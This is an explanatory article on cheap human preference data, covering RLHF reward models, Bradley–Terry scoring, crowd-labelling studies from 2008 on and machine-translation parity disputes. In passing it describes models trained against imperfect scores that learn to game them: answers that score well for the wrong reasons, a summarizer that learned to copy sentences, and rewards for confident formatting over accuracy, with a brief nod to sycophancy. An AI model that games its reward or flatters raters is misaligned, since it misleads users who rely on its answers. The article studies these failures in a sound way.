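# Cheap human preference data and the pull of surface features

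## How human preferences are collected, and what counts as a surface feature

Human preference data are records of people choosing between the outputs of an AI system. Usually a person, called a rater, sees a prompt and two answers to it, and marks the better answer. Each such judgment is a preference comparison. Raters may be employees, contractors or visitors to a website. Companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) collect many comparisons, partly to train their models and partly to find out which model people like best. The cheaper ways of collecting comparisons have a weakness, because a rater can judge an answer's length, layout and confident tone at a glance but usually has to do some work to tell whether it is true.

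### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and shifts towards whatever scores well, so it needs a score. In chess, the result of the game is enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. It's unclear how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces a robot that scores well without doing what people wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, asked which was better, and fitted a scoring function to the choices. With about an hour of this feedback, the robot learned to do a backflip.

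A clear explanation or a kind reply is hard to reduce to a formula, and writing one takes effort. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. Developers can leave raters out when a task has a right answer that a program can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement-learning prompts all had such a check, so its developers trained on the checks alone. Much of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way, and developers still use human choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to workers on data platforms.

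Comparisons are also used to rank finished models. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that had gathered more than 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and presses a button to pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Developers run similar comparisons inside their own products. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests new ChatGPT versions on a small share of users and looks at their side-by-side preferences and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

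### From a choice to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the standard training procedure at OpenAI to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by people. Then they had the model write several answers to each of a set of prompts, most of which customers had typed into earlier versions of the product. The answers to a prompt differed because a model chooses its words partly at random. A rater ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave thirty-six. The ranking dataset contained about 33,000 prompts.

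Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than raters could read, so the next step is to train a reward model that predicts which answers raters would prefer. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. In the last step, the language model being trained writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the language model drifted from its starting point, because hard training against an imperfect score produces answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

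The formula that links choices to numbers dates from 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a score *s* and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Say answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, since only the difference counts. In practice, statisticians start with the wins and losses and look for the scores that make those results most probable. Chess ratings use the same idea. A leaderboard has one score for each model, while a reward model is a network that outputs a score for each individual answer.

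The formula has no term for why A won. Suppose that raters who face two equally good answers pick the longer one 60% of the time. Being longer is then worth ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, and a model that writes longer answers than its rivals gets that bonus in every comparison. A reward model fitted to the same choices will tend to give longer answers the same bonus, and RLHF will train the language model to write them. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which accounts for random mistakes but not for a bias that most raters share. To correct for such biases, analysts of public votes later added terms for length and formatting to the formula, a method known as style control.

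Developers can also use a reward model trained on preferences they did not collect. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook with the same title as the survey, reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses an open reward model for all the scores in its RLHF stage and subtracts a penalty for length.

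### What agreement between raters measures

Researchers usually check preference data by measuring the agreement rate, which is how often two raters, or a rater and an expert, make the same choice. The raters who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time, so these raters were 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians often report agreement in this corrected form, calculated as (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

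Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowd workers (raters hired by the task through an online marketplace) compare pairs of responses and answer "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". One worker agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". The workers chose "equal" for about 31% of comparisons, and people answering at random in those proportions would have scored roughly 55% under the same rule, not 50%. The 62.7% result is therefore only about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

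The form of the question also affects which answers people appear to prefer. Bansal and colleagues had other workers score the same answers one at a time, from 1 to 7, and then inferred a preference for each pair from the scores. The result matched the direct comparison in only 41% of cases. Most mismatches were a tie under one method and a preference under the other, while reversals made up about 14% of the total. Part of the gap is ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers did the two tasks.

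Raters can agree often and still be wrong. Two raters who always pick the longer answer agree 100% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the first group's screening test, and this unscreened group agreed with one another more often, at 77.3%. The researchers also trained reward models on some of the screened raters and tested them on the others. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so the reward models had learned something that raters have in common. These percentages are consistent with either an ability to recognize good answers or a preference for long ones.

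### Surface features, substance and the cost of checking

A surface feature is a property of an answer that a rater can see without checking its content, such as length, bold text, bullet points, fluent sentences or a confident tone. Agreement with the rater's opinion is similar, since the rater notices it at once. Substance is what a rater can judge only by checking, such as whether the facts are right, whether anything important is missing and whether the reasoning holds.

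It takes about a second to see that one answer is twice as long as another. Checking a fact takes longer, though estimates of how long vary enormously. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports more than four hours for a text of about 400 words and twenty sentences, or some twelve minutes a sentence, most of it spent finding evidence. The professional annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) averaged three minutes a claim, but they started with up to ten candidate web pages. The annotators for *MUCH* (2025) were faster still, marking roughly 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds, simply as factual or not. Even at that speed, checking two answers with twenty claims each would take nearly seven minutes.

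The contractors who judged Christiano and colleagues' video clips took three to five seconds per pair. That was probably long enough, because nearly everything that mattered in a two-second clip was visible. Raters can also compare two paragraphs in five seconds, but in that time they mostly see surface features.

Pay also encourages quick judgments. A crowd worker paid 20 cents per comparison would earn \$24 an hour at thirty seconds each, but only \$1.20 an hour at ten minutes each. An unpaid visitor to a voting site loses no wages by checking the answers, but gains nothing by it either. This can matter even when raters are neither lazy nor dishonest. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of behavioural research which found that people often have no ready-made preference to report, and build one on the spot from whatever is salient.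 Time pressure encourages snap judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to have real and stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but this is doubtful when the difference is hard to see.

An invented example shows how a rater can choose the wrong answer. A shopper in Germany asks a chatbot how long the law allows for returning shoes bought online. Answer A runs to 250 words under bold headings. It names the relevant European directive, explains how to pack the shoes and whom to notify, and states firmly that the shopper has thirty days. Answer B reads: "Fourteen days from delivery. You don't have to give a reason." B is right, but A's figure sounds plausible because many shops voluntarily offer thirty days, and most of A's other claims are true. A rater who doesn't know the law would have to look up the relevant clause to discover the error. A rater with half a minute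 may instead choose A because it looks more thorough and professional.

If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the wrong answer, the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.85 points above the right one. A reward model fitted to many such choices learns to give high scores to headings and firm statements, and the error about the deadline does not lower the answer's score. A shopper who relies on that answer sends the shoes back on day twenty, after the deadline has passed. OpenAI had a related problem in 2019, when a summarizer trained on hired raters' choices learned mainly to copy sentences from the source.

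### What makes collection naive

Naive collection means gathering comparisons from untrained raters, with little guidance, one overall question and no check on their work. Each of these makes it easier for raters to judge answers by surface features instead of substance. The single question ("Which answer is better?") leaves raters to decide what makes an answer better. Ghafouri and colleagues note that even "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If nobody audits the choices, nobody can tell a rater who verified every claim from one who only looked at the headings.

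Some ways of collecting preferences are more naive than others. The InstructGPT project's was less naive than some. It used about forty contractors, most of them selected by a screening test, who worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. In evaluations they also answered separate yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer made things up. Visitors to Chatbot Arena get no training and give one overall verdict, but they write their own prompts and so know what they wanted. Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers fall in between. They saw solved examples, went through a qualification round and earned \$18 an hour, and the answers they preferred were on average no longer than the ones they rejected. All the answers came from a single model under a tight length limit, so length had little chance to affect their choices, but the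 result is still a reason not to assume that raters always favour the longer text.

Raters who favour a surface feature may be right to do so. Headings help a reader find things, and a longer answer may be more complete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for longer answers among the common errors in preference data, but also notes that one user may want detail that another finds excessive. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives an example comparison between two replies about the capital of France. The rater preferred the reply that added a date and the Eiffel Tower to the one that said only "Paris". Perhaps the rater wanted the context, or perhaps the extra detail just looked like more effort, since few people would stop to check the date.

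In real data, accuracy and surface features such as length often occur together. Liu and colleagues reprint an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence warning that political positions can change. The rater chose the second answer, which was both longer and accurate, so the recorded choice doesn't show which quality decided it. To separate the two, someone has to check the facts independently, or change an answer's length and layout without changing its content.

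## Cheap crowd labels from 2008, and what adding raters can fix

Paying an expert to check every item is expensive, so between 2008 and 2010 several researchers tested whether a few cheap raters could replace one expert. They hired the raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, where a worker often earned a cent or less per judgment. The first results were encouraging.

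### Small tasks with short answers

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected ten crowd workers' answers for every item in five language tasks that experts had already done. The workers rated how much anger, fear or joy a headline expressed, scored how similar two words are, decided whether one sentence follows from another, said which of two events in a text came first, and picked the right sense of the word "president" in a paragraph. Altogether they supplied 21,690 labels (single human judgments about a piece of text) for \$25.82.

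One worker was usually worse than one expert. On the headlines, a typical expert's emotion ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, where 1 is a perfect match. A single worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the experts', but averaging ten workers' ratings raised it to 0.67. It took four workers on average to match an expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and even ten fell slightly short for fear.

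Workers did well on the other tasks too. The majority vote of ten workers was correct on 89.7% of the sentence pairs, a task on which experts agree with one another 91% to 96% of the time. For the word "president", the workers' label differed from the expert label in only one of 177 cases. In that case the expert label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

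Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to recognize emotions in headlines. For five of the seven ratings, it did better when trained on one set of workers' labels than on a single expert's. They suggest that any individual, expert or not, has strong personal leanings, which a set of labels from several workers mixes together. Personal leanings partly cancel out when mixed.

These tasks suited untrained raters. Everything a worker needed was on the screen, so checking an item took little more than looking at it, and a layperson can tell what "the Egyptian president" means as well as a linguist can.

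Translation seems harder, because a judge should know both languages. Callison-Burch (2009), in *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, got around this by showing workers a professional translation next to the machine ones. For \$9.75, workers redid a set of expert judgments from a 2008 competition between eleven German–English translation systems. Each of 200 screens showed five machine translations of a sentence, and five workers ranked each set. Callison-Burch counted how often workers and experts gave the same verdict on a pair of translations (better, worse or tied), which would happen a third of the time by chance. One worker agreed with the experts 41% of the time, and five workers combined agreed 53%. The experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time, which is 37% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

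Some workers were clearly not trying. The busiest one completed 190 screens and agreed with the experts about as often as chance would predict. When Callison-Burch gave more weight to workers with a good record, the combined judgments of five workers agreed with the experts as often as the experts agreed among themselves. It made little difference whether a good record meant agreeing with experts or with other workers. So when most workers are roughly right, a researcher can find the bad ones without paying an expert.

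### An early warning from summarization

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, tried the same approach on a task that takes more reading. At the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, experts had scored programs that condense ten news articles into 100 words. Gillick and Liu estimate that a judge needs about 25 minutes to read or skim the ten articles and another five to assess a summary. To save time, they gave crowd workers two expert-written reference summaries instead of the articles. The workers scored eight systems on 44 topics, from 1 to 10, for overall quality, linguistic quality and content. Two workers judged each summary for seven cents apiece, and the evaluation cost \$55 in total.

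One of the eight systems just copied the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reached 100 words. The result reads well, because a journalist wrote it as continuous prose, but it ignores the other nine articles. Both the experts and the crowd workers gave it the top score for linguistic quality. For overall quality, the experts ranked it sixth, significantly below the best three systems, while the crowd workers ranked it first. Its lead over the experts' favourite was tiny (7.06 against 7.03), so first place may have been luck, but the workers also scored it significantly above four of the other systems. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability either matters more to amateurs than to experts or is easier for them to recognize.

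The workers' scores were also very noisy. Two workers who scored the same summary for overall quality differed by 2.4 points on average. Differences between workers explained 44% of the variation in the crowd's scores, while differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 5%. For the experts the figures were 28% and 13%. The crowd's scores were this noisy even though Gillick and Liu admitted only workers with a good approval record and rejected nearly 30% of the work, mostly because it was finished in under 25 seconds. The experts were not fully consistent either. The conference had received 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the same expert gave both copies the same overall score only a little more than half the time.

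Adding workers would have reduced the noise, but Gillick and Liu doubted that it would have reproduced the experts' ranking. The study was small, and the workers might have done better if they had seen the original articles. But the same workers ranked the copying program only fourth when they scored content separately, so the question about overall quality was probably part of the problem. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) makes the same criticism of single overall judgments and favours Gillick and Liu's proposed remedy of asking many small questions, each about whether a summary contains a particular piece of information.

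### When a majority is right

The case for adding raters rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers, each rater is right with the same probability *p*, and the raters' errors are independent, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

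If five raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. The chance of exactly four is 25.9%, and of all five 7.8%. For larger groups it's easier to look at the share of raters who are right. If each of *n* raters is right with probability *p*, that share averages *p*, and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 25 raters this is about ten percentage points, so the majority is wrong only if the share falls about one standard deviation, from 60% to below 50%. The majority is therefore right about 85% of the time. With 101 raters the standard deviation is about five points and the majority is right 98% of the time.

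By the same arithmetic, if each rater is right only 40% of the time, majority votes among 5, 25 and 101 raters are right 32%, 15% and 2% of the time, respectively. More votes make the group's answer more predictable, but that helps only if the typical rater is right more than half the time.

Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes, so keeping them apart is not enough to make their judgments independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that secret voting only stops voters from influencing one another. They still respond to common causes, such as the same misleading witness or the same habits of thought. When raters compare two chatbot answers, bold headings on one of them are a common cause, because every rater sees them.

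Suppose that raters are right 75% of the time on 80% of items, but only 35% of the time on the other 20%, where a surface feature misleads them. A single vote is then right 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 67% of the time. Taking the majority of five votes per item raises accuracy to 76%, and 25 votes raise it to 81%. With more votes, accuracy falls back towards 80%, because the majority is sometimes right by luck on the misleading items, and this happens less often as votes are added. With unlimited votes, the majority is right on every ordinary item and wrong on every misleading one. Someone who knew only the 67% figure and assumed that votes were independent would wrongly expect a large enough crowd to be right almost always.

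The raters in this example don't influence one another, but their errors are correlated. If one rater gets an item wrong, the chance that it's a misleading item rises from 20% to 39%, and the next rater's chance of being right falls from 67% to 59%. An analyst can't identify the misleading items from the vote counts alone. On a misleading item, 100 votes would split about 65 to 35 for the wrong answer. Pure guessing would produce a margin that large less than once in a hundred tries, so an analyst who looked only at the counts would mark the item as settled.

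### Weighting raters by reliability

Weighting raters by their reliability is more refined than taking a majority vote. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates in medical records when nobody knows the true answers. Applied to raters, the method can start by treating the majority's answers as provisionally true and counting how often each rater departs from them. It then recalculates the answers with more weight on the raters who seem reliable, re-estimates everyone's error rate against the new answers, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

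In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, a rater with accuracy *a* gets a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% rater outvotes five 60% raters. A rater who clicks at random gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Snow and colleagues estimated the weights from a small set of expert answers and raised accuracy by about 4% on sentence pairs and 3.4% on event ordering. Weighting works well against careless workers like the busiest one in Callison-Burch's experiment.

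Adding raters works badly against a bias they share. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for building training data from unreliable labels, explains that the Dawid–Skene model assumes raters err independently once the true answer is fixed, and that a rater's accuracy doesn't depend on the item. Both assumptions fail when one group of items misleads nearly all the raters.

The method can then give more weight to less accurate raters. This happens with the earlier mix of 80% ordinary and 20% misleading items if most raters are skimmers, who are right on 90% of ordinary items but fall for the surface feature on 90% of misleading ones. One careful rater checks everything and is right 95% of the time on both kinds. With enough skimmers, the majority is right on the ordinary items and wrong on the misleading ones. The careful rater therefore agrees with the majority on only 77% of items,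 while a skimmer agrees on 90%, although their true accuracies are 95% and 74%. Weights based on agreement with the majority are 1.2 for the careful rater and 2.2 for a skimmer, but the true accuracies would justify about 2.9 and 1.0.

Some expert answers would correct these weights if the experts had labelled enough misleading items. But weights can't recover an answer that hardly any rater gave. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how serious this problem is when the raters are nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, much like one of Snow and colleagues' tasks, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent for items of similar difficulty, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single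 model scored 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of raters and φ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. If the errors are independent, φ = 0 and all *k* votes count. In Kohli's main test φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method and a simpler weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual result and the result with independent errors, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers. People may differ from one another more than these models do, so the figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to human crowds,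 but the formula still gives an upper limit for any group whose errors are correlated. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when a label needs further review, lists response length among the things that consistently sway AI judges.

### More votes and false confidence

Leaderboards have a related problem, because their analysts want to know how large the difference between two models is and how sure they can be of it. Suppose models A and B give answers that are equal in substance, but A wins 55% of comparisons because its layout is more attractive. After 100 votes, the standard error of A's win rate (the typical size of its random error) is about five points, so 55% is one standard error from an even split and a sensible analyst would call it inconclusive. After 10,000 votes, the standard error is half a point and the same 55% is ten standard errors from an even split. A now looks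 better beyond reasonable doubt, even though its answers are no better in substance.

Statisticians split the error of such an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

The variance is that of a single vote, and *n* is the number of votes. The formula comes from writing the error as a fixed part (the bias) plus a random part that averages zero, then squaring the sum. The cross term averages to zero, and averaging *n* independent votes divides the variance by *n*. In this example the bias is 0.05, so its square is 0.0025. The variance term is also about 0.0025 at 100 votes, and it falls to 0.000025 at 10,000. The typical error, which is the square root of the two terms added together, therefore falls from about seven points to five. The remaining five points come from the bias and will stay however many people vote. A hundred raters who ignored layout would also have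 had a typical error of about five points.

Whether the 55% counts as an error depends on what someone wants to measure. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that averaging *m* randomly chosen raters gives an unbiased estimate of the share of the population that prefers an answer, with variance proportional to 1/*m*. A company that wants to know which model people will pick can therefore trust the 10,000 votes, as long as the voters resemble its customers. It would be a mistake to use the same result to judge which model's answers are more accurate or complete.

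### Large samples that choose themselves

The voters may well not resemble the customers. People who vote on Chatbot Arena decide for themselves to take part, and this adds a bias of its own. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the damage:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

*N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people who respond, and σ is the spread of opinion in the population, which is 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether people respond and what they would say. In a random sample, ρ is very close to zero because selection doesn't depend on opinion. When people choose whether to take part, ρ is usually further from zero, and analysts can't estimate it from the sample without answers from the people who didn't respond.

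Even a tiny ρ can make a huge sample inaccurate. Meng used a survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump, which means that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to say they would vote for him. Suppose that 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, respond. Then √((N − n)/n) is about 10, and the error is −0.005 × 10 × 0.5, so the estimate is about 2.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size. But the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.06 points for 2.3 million responses, so the analyst would be confident in an estimate whose error is about forty times the stated margin.

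*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) tested the formula by comparing three surveys with the government's count of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post and given tablets if they needed them, was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate of national uptake was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A ρ of only about 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error. The Facebook survey had too few respondents without a college degree, and its weighting didn't correct for education, though Bradley and colleagues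 say this explains only part of the error. The larger survey was also less accurate in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey of about 25,000 people and 14% in one of about 2,700.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which they helped to design and run. They accept that it overestimated vaccination, but point out that it was meant to detect changes and compare places, which a constant bias doesn't distort. In late March, when states were hard to tell apart, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them as accurately as the survey did. By early May the survey's ranking of the states matched the official one fairly well. Bradley and colleagues reply that the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey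 also exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading.

Raters' preference for long or well-formatted answers can change the order of models on a leaderboard, because it raises the scores of the models that write such answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani's defence would apply to a leaderboard if raters' habits instead added the same amount to every model's score.

Meng's formula accounts for who responds but not for errors in the responses themselves, and Meng states that it applies only when the recorded responses can be trusted. If everyone in the population votes, *N* − *n* is zero and the error from self-selection disappears. But in the example of the two equal models, the one with the better layout would still get 55% of the votes.

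## Translation and text generation, 2018 to 2021: untrained raters against experts

Callison-Burch's crowd workers judged machine translations well in 2009, partly because the translations were poor. Anyone who reads English can see scrambled word order or a missing verb. In the mid-2010s developers moved to neural networks, which write much smoother sentences, and more of the remaining errors were ones a reader could find only by checking the original text.

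### A claim of human parity

In 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine translations and their scores for human ones. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English version and used a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each, while Google Translate scored 54.1.

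Hassan and colleagues collected their ratings carefully. They mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded ratings from workers who failed to notice them. Three workers scored each item, and the evaluation was repeated on several samples. They also followed the usual procedure of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main competition.

But under this definition of parity, a difference that raters can't see looks the same as no difference. The workers could tell a weak system from a strong one, since they rated Google Translate about 14 points lower, but it was less clear that they could tell a strong system's output from a professional translator's.

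Hassan and colleagues published their data, and Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) reanalysed it in *Attaining the Unattainable?* They pointed out that about half of the 2,001 Chinese test sentences were originally written in English. A person had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so these sentences were probably easier for a machine to translate.

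Toral and colleagues had five people rank the translations again, this time in their original order and with the neighbouring Chinese sentences visible. The raters had no significant preference between human and machine translations of sentences originally written in English, but they clearly preferred the human translations of those originally written in Chinese. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the Microsoft crowd workers' scores using only the originally Chinese sentences, the human translation also scored significantly higher. So part of the parity result came from the test sentences rather than the raters.

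The choice of raters also mattered. Two of the five were professional translators, and three were language-technology researchers who spoke Chinese natively. When Toral and colleagues turned the rankings into scores, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's system, while the researchers put it 0.38 ahead, which was not a significant difference. Agreement among the professionals was 25% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 13% among the researchers. Five raters is a very small sample, though, and none was a crowd worker.

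### Professionals who read the whole article

Experts can miss the difference too. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators with nearly fourteen years' experience on average to compare the Microsoft translation with the human one, without telling them which was which. The translators judged some single sentences in random order and some complete news articles.

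Four of the translators saw the Chinese source and chose the version that expressed its meaning better. On single sentences, leaving ties aside, they picked the human translation 86 times out of 189, or 46%, which is consistent with no preference. On whole articles, they picked it 104 times out of 178, or 58%. A margin that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" at different points. A rater who sees only the sentence with "WeChat Move" has no reason to object to the name. Even the translators, who had the skill to notice the inconsistency, needed to see the rest of the article to do so.

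Another four translators saw only the English and chose the better-written text. They preferred the human version for both single sentences (62%) and whole articles (69%). This surprised Läubli and colleagues, because fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural translation. The machine's English was not good enough to fool professionals. It may have fooled less practised readers, but this experiment didn't include any.

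A preference for the human version doesn't prove that it was more accurate, so several of the same researchers counted mistakes. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) report that a bilingual co-author checked translations of 150 sentences without knowing which were human and which were machine. The machine made at least one error in 118 sentences and the human translator in 81. A count by someone outside the team would have been better, but this one fits what the hired translators preferred.

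The team also ordered a second professional translation, which an editor polished heavily to make the English read well. The polished version left out part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 22 for the first human translation and 34 for the machine translation. When translators compared the two human versions sentence by sentence for accuracy, they chose the unpolished one 57% of the time and the polished one 33%.

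Läubli and colleagues also re-examined the older evidence for crowdsourcing. The "experts" whom Callison-Burch's workers matched in 2009 were developers of translation software. They may not have been skilled translators, so his result may show only that one group of non-translators could stand in for another.

More claims of parity followed at WMT in 2019, where crowd workers had supplied about two thirds of the judgments and researchers the rest. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, tested three of them again with translators and with bilingual people who were not translators. The results were mixed:

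- From English to German, neither group had a significant preference. WMT had found the machine better than the human, and Toral's results support parity but not superiority.
- From English to Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human translation. Here the non-translators saw the difference as well as the translators did.
- From German to English, two translators preferred the human version that WMT had scored level with the machine. The only non-translator preferred the machine by 66% to 19%.

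One person's preferences are thin evidence about non-translators in general. Much stronger evidence came the following year.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google had professional translators re-evaluate translations from the 2020 WMT competition. They covered English to German (1,418 segments, each usually about a sentence long) and Chinese to English (2,000 segments). For each language pair they chose ten sets of translations, including three by people for English to German and two for Chinese to English. Six translators worked on each pair with access to the complete documents, and each segment received ratings from three of them.

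The translators didn't give an overall score. They highlighted each error, named its type (a mistranslation, an omission, bad grammar and so on) and said how serious it was. The method is a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a framework that European research projects had developed in the 2010s. Points are penalties, so lower is better:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major: could confuse or mislead the reader | 5 |
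| Minor: noticeable, but the meaning survives | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a matter of the rater's taste | 0 |
| Non-translation: the whole segment is too garbled to mark up | 25 |

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, which kept the ranking stable and still separated the systems. A rater marks at most five errors in a segment, so the worst possible score is 25.

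Suppose a Chinese sentence means "The clinic, which opened in May, treats forty patients a day." System A translates it as "The clinic, which opened in March, treats forty patients a day", with no full stop. The wrong month is a major error and the missing full stop is a minor punctuation error, so A gets 5.1 penalty points. System B writes "The clinic, which opened in the May, is treating forty patients each a day." It has two minor grammar errors, so it gets 2 points. If one of three raters missed the wrong month, A's average would be (5.1 + 5.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 3.4, which is still worse than B's score. Someone who read only the English would almost certainly prefer A.

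Freitag and colleagues also wanted to know how much of any difference came from the raters and how much from the method. So they had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6, with the source text and the rest of the document available. For Chinese to English, the human translations and two of the eight machine systems came out as follows:

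| | WMT crowd | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 9th of 9 | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 8th | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |

The original WMT crowd ranked Human B last, while both groups of professionals ranked it second. This comparison isn't entirely fair to the crowd, because the WMT workers never saw the Chinese source text. They could only compare each translation with another human translation, so they may have marked Human B down for differing from it.

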